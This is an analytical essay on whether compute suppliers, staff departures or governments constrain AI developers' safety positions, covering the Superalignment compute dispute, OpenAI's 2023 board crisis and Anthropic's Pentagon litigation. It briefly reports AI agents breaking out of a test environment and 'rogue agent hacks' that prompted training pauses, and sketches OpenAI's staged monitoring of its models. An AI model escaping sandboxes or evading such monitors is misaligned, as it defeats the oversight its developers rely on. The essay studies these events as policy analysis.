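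SpaceX has more direct power over Anthropic. If Anthropic began a six-month delay after the initial periods had ended and SpaceX gave notice at once, Anthropic would lose SpaceX's capacity halfway through. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has publicly criticised Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Musk also said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term.

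SpaceX would lose a lot too. One customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other users for the chips because of "the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". It had an incentive to say so because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts.

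OpenAI has also depended heavily on a supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in 2025 costs to Microsoft. Rolfes adds that Nvidia supports the debts OpenAI takes on to build data centres, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips in return. There seems to be no public case of a supplier cutting off a frontier developer because of a safety position. But suppliers may not need to make threats, since a developer can see from its contracts how much it depends on them.

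### The promise to the Superalignment team

The clearest example of a dispute over compute for safety comes from OpenAI. In July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

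The team never received close to 20%, according to six people Kahn (2024) interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI gave it a much smaller amount in the ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for more chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

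One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The share the New Yorker reported would fit the second reading. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the first year was over.

The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. Its leaders said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August.

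The promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, so scarcity may not explain all of this. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. If OpenAI's total had doubled each year, the same chips would have made up 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two.

Kahn's sources also pointed to office politics. They said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it compute. Five of them said access got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, although another said the problems had existed from the start. Scarcity explains why the safety team had to compete for chips but not why it lost, and more chips might not have saved the team.

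After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI began using AI to check much more of the activity of its most capable models. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this newer monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the company can therefore do about 83% as much of that inference as before. It will not charge customers for the added compute, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

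The newer 20% figure applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, so it isn't comparable to the older one. But the monitoring may be harder to cut. OpenAI requires it for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, so a research team can't do those runs without spending compute on monitoring. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had to request its compute again every quarter. The new rule is only a few months old, and the only evidence outsiders have that OpenAI follows it is OpenAI's own statement.

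### Whether a pause frees compute

If compute is scarce, delaying a training run might free some of it for serving customers or for safety research. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models stay on sale during its delay. The company could in principle use the freed chips to earn more from them.

Suppose the delayed training run would have used a fifth of Anthropic's compute. At the third quarter's rate of spending, six weeks of that capacity costs about $0.9 billion. If customers were waiting for it and paid twice its cost, Anthropic would gain $1.8 billion in revenue. If no customers were waiting, Anthropic could still use the chips for safety research without taking compute from anyone else.

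A developer whose capacity is growing can also make up some of the lost time. For example, a training run that would take 100 days with the chips available in November would take 80 days with 25% more chips in January, so starting 42 days late would delay the finish by only 22 days. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of its capacity in December, so it may have had more chips to train with in January.

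Limited computing power makes it harder to judge how much a developer gives up for safety. A developer that delays training for safety reasons loses little if the chips for its next run have not arrived. It also loses less by restricting a release, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model, if it couldn't have served everyone anyway. There is no public evidence that Anthropic delayed its training because it lacked chips.

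OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was less convenient than this argument suggests. It stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller runs and work on customer products continued. But OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards. Many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and engineers moved safety research first. During such a wait, a developer can have idle chips that its researchers aren't yet allowed to use.

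Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after two incidents with its own models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, about two weeks after announcing its pause. Neither company said a shortage of compute made it resume.

Those who see compute as the limit reply that the bills for chips continue during a pause. Tech Times argues that leases and debts make it harder to slow down, because lenders count on those payments. But a developer that pauses training can keep paying for as long as it has the money, so the limit is money rather than chips. The waste would be large, since leaving a fifth of its compute idle for a year would cost Anthropic about $8 billion at the third quarter's rate.

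Giving up the chips could be worse for Anthropic than leaving them idle. SpaceX could use them to train xAI's models or rent them to another developer, and Google is already a customer. Anthropic would pay less but help its competitors catch up. In any case, it can't return the chips quickly. If it gives notice as soon as the contracts allow, the first agreement will end around early April 2027 and the second around the end of May, long after a six-week delay is over.

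### Whether compute binds safety positions

The price of compute suggests that it was scarce in 2026. Anthropic blamed much of its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term contracts, which made up about half of its spending on compute. But the company was willing to pay, so the shortage limited its profits more clearly than its safety work.

Developers have also worked hard to get around the shortage. Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work between different makers' chips. It is also arranging dedicated data centres through its Anthropic Direct programme, with rent of $125.2 billion over five-year leases. OpenAI designed its monitoring in stages, with simple detectors that check everything and pass only suspicious activity to models that need more compute. OpenAI's design is better evidence about safety than Anthropic's efforts, because OpenAI had a reason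 to save compute on the safety work itself.

It is less clear that more compute makes developers more cautious. Anthropic seems to have raised its usage limits when it got new chips, as we would expect if a lack of compute had been limiting sales. It also announced its longest delay after a large increase in compute. But, as with its record fundraising, the timing alone doesn't show that the extra chips led to the delay.

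If compute is what stops companies from pausing, those that need outside compute least should find it easiest to pause. Yet when Nolan wrote in early September 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such pauses, and both rented much of their compute. This comparison isn't quite fair, since both were responding to incidents with their own models. But SpaceX had enough spare chips to rent hundreds of thousands of them to Anthropic, so a chip shortage can hardly be what kept xAI from doing more safety research.

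## The case that losing staff is the limit

Anthropic's researchers can resign whenever they like, whereas its shareholders can't ask the company for their money back and its chip suppliers are bound by contracts. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, only a fairly small number of people know from experience how to build the best models and improve them. Much of what they know, such as which experiments failed and why, isn't written down. If a few hundred of them left, a developer would still have its data centres but would use them much less effectively. Most of them work in California, which generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can start at a rival within weeks.

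Staff also tend to leave in groups. Within a day in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues soon followed him. In August, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other well-known researchers to found a start-up.

A safety delay gives researchers a financial reason to leave, because much of their pay is in shares. Suppose a researcher will receive shares worth $2 million at today's price at the end of each of the next four years. If the price rises by 50% a year, the shares will be worth a total of about $24.4 million when they arrive. If the delay only postpones this growth by six months, it costs the researcher about $4.5 million. If it convinces investors that the company has fallen behind for good, and growth drops to 20% a year, it costs $11.5 million.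 The researcher can avoid these losses by moving to a rival that offers the same package without the delay.

### Two groups who might leave

Holding a safety position may drive out people who want to build the best model or get rich, while dropping it may drive out people who joined because of safety. Managers therefore can't keep everyone just by being less cautious. If 20 researchers a month would resign over a long delay and 25 a month would resign if the company cancelled the delay, fear of losing staff is a reason to continue it.

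The balance depends on whom the company has hired. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but that it now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who said that Amodei was worried about new recruits coming for the money. If that is happening, a delay that Anthropic's staff would have welcomed in 2022 may be harder to sustain now.

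A safety position can also take away things other than pay that researchers care about. Axios lists access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to choose technical approaches. Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025, reportedly to stop competitors benefiting, and analysts at the data company Zeki think this made the company less attractive to researchers. A developer that kept results secret for safety reasons would probably have the same problem.

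### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

People who think losing staff is the main limit usually cite OpenAI, where nearly all employees threatened to leave and the board gave in within two days.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board. Brockman resigned that day, as did three senior researchers. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

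Investors began pressing for Altman's return on Saturday. The board agreed in principle to resign but let the deadline pass. On Sunday, after more talks, it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, instead of bringing Altman back. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving.

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit. On Monday, staff circulated a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman. The letter said Microsoft had offered every OpenAI employee a job in the new unit, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. The Irish Times's *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a board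 member who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back under a mostly new board.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from staff and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its April valuation. The day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell said they expected the sale to fail or the price to fall, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Thrive signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. After he returned, The Information reported that the sale was back on track, and employees got an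 extra month to take part, until January 5, 2024, according to HRKatha.

If the 770 employees had been the only sellers and had sold equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. OpenAI would have received nothing, because the investors were buying existing shares, so losing the sale wouldn't have left the company short of cash. The sale therefore affected the board's decision mainly by giving employees a reason to want Altman back.

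In 2026, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified about the crisis at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and made the threat of a mass departure much more credible, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that its lawyers had prepared a new company by November 18. Nadella was worried that OpenAI's staff would leave anyway and start or join a competitor.

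Nadella's testimony also gives an idea of what the staff were worth. The American Bazaar reported an estimate of nearly $25 billion to hire Altman and many of the employees and match their pay and shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) put it at up to $29 billion. If all 770 had moved, that would have been $32 million to $38 million each. Microsoft was ready to spend about twice as much to hire them as the $13 billion it invested in OpenAI in total.

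The order of events suggests that the threat from staff decided the outcome. Investors had been pressing the board since Saturday, yet on Sunday it still chose a different chief executive. The board gave way only after almost all employees threatened to leave. But their threat would have been weaker without Microsoft's money, and researchers who moved to Microsoft would have had little to work with without its chips. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

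Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left. The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and signing carried little risk once most of their colleagues had signed. Toner later said many employees were afraid of retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Some may have signed for that reason, or to protect the share sale, or because they thought the board had behaved badly.

The board may also not have been taking a safety position. Directors mentioned concerns about safety procedures as well as Altman's honesty, but Shear denied that they had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The board wasn't asking staff to accept a delay, and it never gave them a clear explanation. When a chief executive announces a delay and explains it, as Amodei did in November 2026, staff who object have no ousted leader to follow and are more likely to leave a few at a time.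 The crisis is good evidence that staff can overturn a board's decision within days, but weaker evidence that they would do so over a delay.

### Which developers keep their researchers

Two data companies, SignalFire and Zeki, have published most of the available figures. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a large database of careers, measured how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. Zeki counted arrivals and departures among 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. The hiring figures in the third column below are also SignalFire's, as OODAloop reported them in 2025.

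| Developer | Still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 | Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first on all three measures, but the hiring ratios partly reflect how fast each company is growing. If a company's staff grows by a fraction g in a year and it hires r people for each one who leaves, then the number who leave, as a share of the staff it started with, is:

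g / (r − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. Combined with the 2025 ratios of 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI, those growth rates imply that Anthropic would lose about 7 people a year for every 100 it started with, and OpenAI about 21. These figures are rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods. But after two years, Anthropic would still have about 86% of its original staff and OpenAI 63%, which is fairly close to what SignalFire found. So Anthropic seems to keep its people better, but by much less than the ratios suggest.

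In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, often through personal offers from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei refused to match the pay, saying that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* treats Anthropic's 80% retention rate as more impressive for that reason. But the figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, and SignalFire published it before Meta's summer campaign, so it doesn't show how staff responded to the offers.

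Zeki's figures are more useful because they cover all of 2025. They suggest that Anthropic lost few researchers to anyone that year. High pay evidently wasn't enough for Meta to keep its new hires, as several of the people it had paid so much to attract soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

Still, these figures don't show that researchers stay at Anthropic because of its safety positions. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that part of the appeal of OpenAI and Anthropic was getting shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. An employee who expected to make a fortune from Anthropic's listing and one who admired its caution would look the same in the data. The listing may help tell them apart, since staff who stayed mainly for the money will have less reason to remain once they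 can sell their shares.

More recent retention figures are scarce. SignalFire (2026) gives no new rate for individual AI developers. It also leaves Meta's AI staff out of its analysis of AI developers because LinkedIn doesn't list them separately, so the table's 64% for Meta probably describes the whole company.

### Resignations over safety

Anthropic has lost some of the people who cared most about safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a resignation letter quoted by The Decoder, Sharma wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But the letter also described a series of crises beyond AI, so pressure at Anthropic may have been only one of the reasons for leaving. VKTR reported that another Anthropic safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, had recently joined OpenAI. That move is hard to explain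 as a protest against the AI race.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself, in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, although the headline suggests all three years were at Anthropic.

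Coxon told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

Few people give up that much, and employees who would lose shares by protesting may wait until they have received them or never protest at all. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably already received their shares. Until 2024, OpenAI could also cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Public resignations therefore probably understate how many employees object.

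Some objectors stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. An employee in that position can argue for caution from inside the company. Many others signed the petition for a slowdown without resigning.

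On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters in San Francisco. Coxon spoke to the crowd, which demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If many safety researchers came to agree, Anthropic would find it harder to recruit them, even if few of its current staff resigned.

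Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its delay and moved more staff to safety work. Fear of losing more people like Coxon may have contributed. But Amodei had also been responding to that summer's hacking incidents and to political pressure, so the timing doesn't show how much the resignations mattered.

OpenAI kept growing quickly after Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and others left in 2024, which suggests that a developer can lose prominent safety researchers without much commercial damage. Such losses may also make the next safety position easier to abandon, because the people most likely to object have gone. Losing the engineers who train its models hurts a company's business sooner. If managers respond only to how much departures hurt the business, they will listen more to those engineers than to safety researchers.

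### Whether safety practices spread through recruitment

Amodei thinks competition for staff can make the industry more careful. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. This is part of what he calls the "race to the top", which he believes works best when Anthropic has the leading model.

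If Amodei is right, a safety position can attract staff and eventually become less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals copy it. But he doesn't name any practice or company, and he is defending his own strategy. The recruitment data are consistent with his account but don't confirm it, because nobody asked the 20,900 researchers why they moved.

Developers have certainly done some copying. Anthropic published its policy on when it would pause development in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such documents, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish them. To isolate the effect of recruitment, we would need something like recruiters' dated records of why candidates declined, to compare with changes in policy.

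A second test is whether Anthropic loses recruits when it weakens a practice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a complaint from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. He objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its promises to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic was still the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Perhaps few recruits had joined because of those promises, or perhaps other practices and the coming listing outweighed their loss.

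### What happens if AI does more of the research

If AI models can write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, a developer might continue at nearly the same speed after losing half its researchers. According to the list Mowshowitz relays, Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Axios reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of their work, which gives them a reason to accept large offers now.

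So far, AI seems to have made experienced engineers more valuable. SignalFire found that large technology companies hired 25% fewer people overall than in 2019, but only 11% fewer engineers, while hiring of new graduates fell by about 65%. The figures mostly cover ordinary software jobs rather than research posts at frontier developers, but they suggest that companies may first use AI to replace junior staff and depend more on the senior people who direct it.

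If AI lets developers work with fewer senior researchers, the staff limit could become tighter for a while. A developer that can spare a quarter of its senior researchers can lose 100 out of 400, but only 12 out of 50. A group of 12 could leave together for a rival or a start-up, and with AI to help them they would need fewer colleagues to compete with their old employer.

If AI eventually replaces most of the remaining 50 as well, a company would no longer have to worry that its builders would quit over a long delay, or that the people who joined for safety would quit if it dropped the delay.

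## The case that governments are the limit

A government can act against a developer in an afternoon, while customers, lenders and researchers usually take months to abandon one. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. Several agencies began cutting off access within hours.

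Governments also have powers that no customer or investor has. They can block exports. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. Governments can also take a product off the market, as Italy's data protection authority in effect did with ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding age checks and privacy notices. Governments may also be able to force a company to work for them. Three days before Trump's order, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

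A government can also tighten the other limits. About an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the announcement as written, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power while it still had plenty of cash.

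Government pressure can also support safety. Although the Pentagon punished Anthropic for holding a safety position, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that could punish a developer for abandoning one. Competition law, however, may stop developers from holding a position together.

### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke those terms.

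In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. So government pressure led the company to make concessions before anyone threatened it with a penalty, although it isn't clear how many of the dropped restrictions were safety positions.

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that a contractor shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal, argues that such decisions belong to officials who answer to the public. It adds that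 a vendor able to withhold important technology creates a risk for the military even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, saying it could not "in good conscience" agree.

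Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement followed the next day. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included safety protections, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The following morning, Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never reached an agreement.

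### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 law (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
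| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| While the case was pending | Judge blocked the designation on March 26 | Court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin ruled that all three measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press. Lin also found that the 2010 law didn't allow Hegseth to forbid defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. But the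 ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Washington court ruled the other way, 2–1, on the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't switch off a model the military already had, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version in training, and the military would need new versions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some military tasks.

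Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, and that a contractor enforcing its restrictions openly was doing neither. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. Lin thought it was the publicity, because Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its models and gave it a high security clearance. The Washington majority thought it was the refusal to sign. If Lin is right, a developer might be able to keep a restriction as long as it doesn't argue about it in public, but keeping quiet wouldn't help if the majority is right.

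The majority also made it easier for the government to act quickly. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. The court held that the urgency justified this, and that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had since responded and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,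 2026).

### The revenue at stake

The military contract itself was worth very little to Anthropic. Even at the full $200 million over two years, it would have brought in about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much larger. The company told the San Francisco court that, if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the dispute. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

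But Anthropic was growing so fast that a loss of this size soon mattered less. Its quarterly revenue, worked out from the growth rates it reported, was about $4.7 billion at the start of the year, $11.5 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. If the measures had cost it $5 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a quarter, the loss would have been about 26% of its revenue when the dispute began but only 7% six months later. The increase in revenue between the first and second quarters was more than five times this assumed quarterly loss.

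This comparison makes the government look weaker than it was, because Anthropic faced the full measures only briefly. Lin blocked Trump's order and the wider ban after 27 days. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said in the spring that the administration was reportedly letting government staff and contractors keep using Claude. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, but it covers only the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

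Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much business the designation has cost it. Anthropic says it has already lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but it is making that claim in a case it is trying to win. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it said the financial harm "is not fully clear", as quoted in PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but its revenue figures don't show by how much.

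### Whether the pressure failed or the costs are still to come

More than nine months after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic still hadn't accepted them. Investors had given it more than $180 billion since the refusal, and Amazon had agreed in April to supply more computing power, less than two months after Hegseth told military contractors to stay away from the company. The most powerful government in the world had been unable to end Anthropic's position, which needs explaining if governments are the binding constraint.

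Part of the explanation may be that the government wanted Anthropic's models, and a government has less power over a company whose product its agencies are asking for. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering first for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. News reports at about that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

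But the designation may do more damage after the September ruling than it did before. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor that uses Claude for civilian work might rather stop than prove that none of that use touches a military project. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also warns of uncertainty for contractors, although CCIA, a trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, regardless of how the court cases end.

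The Pentagon hasn't softened its position either. In early September, after the San Francisco ruling, Pentagon official Emil Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Appeals in both cases could take years.

Even so, lost defence business is unlikely to force Anthropic to back down. Losing $5 billion a year would be painful, but Anthropic could afford it at the third quarter's rate of sales and with roughly $250 billion in cash. The wider ban was far more dangerous because it threatened the company's suppliers, and only Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing it. If a higher court reversed that ruling, Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The narrow designation is therefore strong evidence that the government failed, but the ban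 is weak evidence because it lasted less than a month.

A smaller developer might not have survived even the narrow designation. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million a year, $60 million of it from military work, and spends $110 million. With $70 million in the bank, it could last seven years, but only one if it lost the military work. A developer of any size would be in even more danger in a country where courts rarely overrule the government.

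The dispute may also have discouraged other companies from taking similar positions. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the San Francisco court that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from debating AI's risks openly. OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in the Washington case, but they wrote as individuals, not for their employers.

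### Laws that punish dropping a position

Several governments now require developers to have safety policies and to follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

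New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

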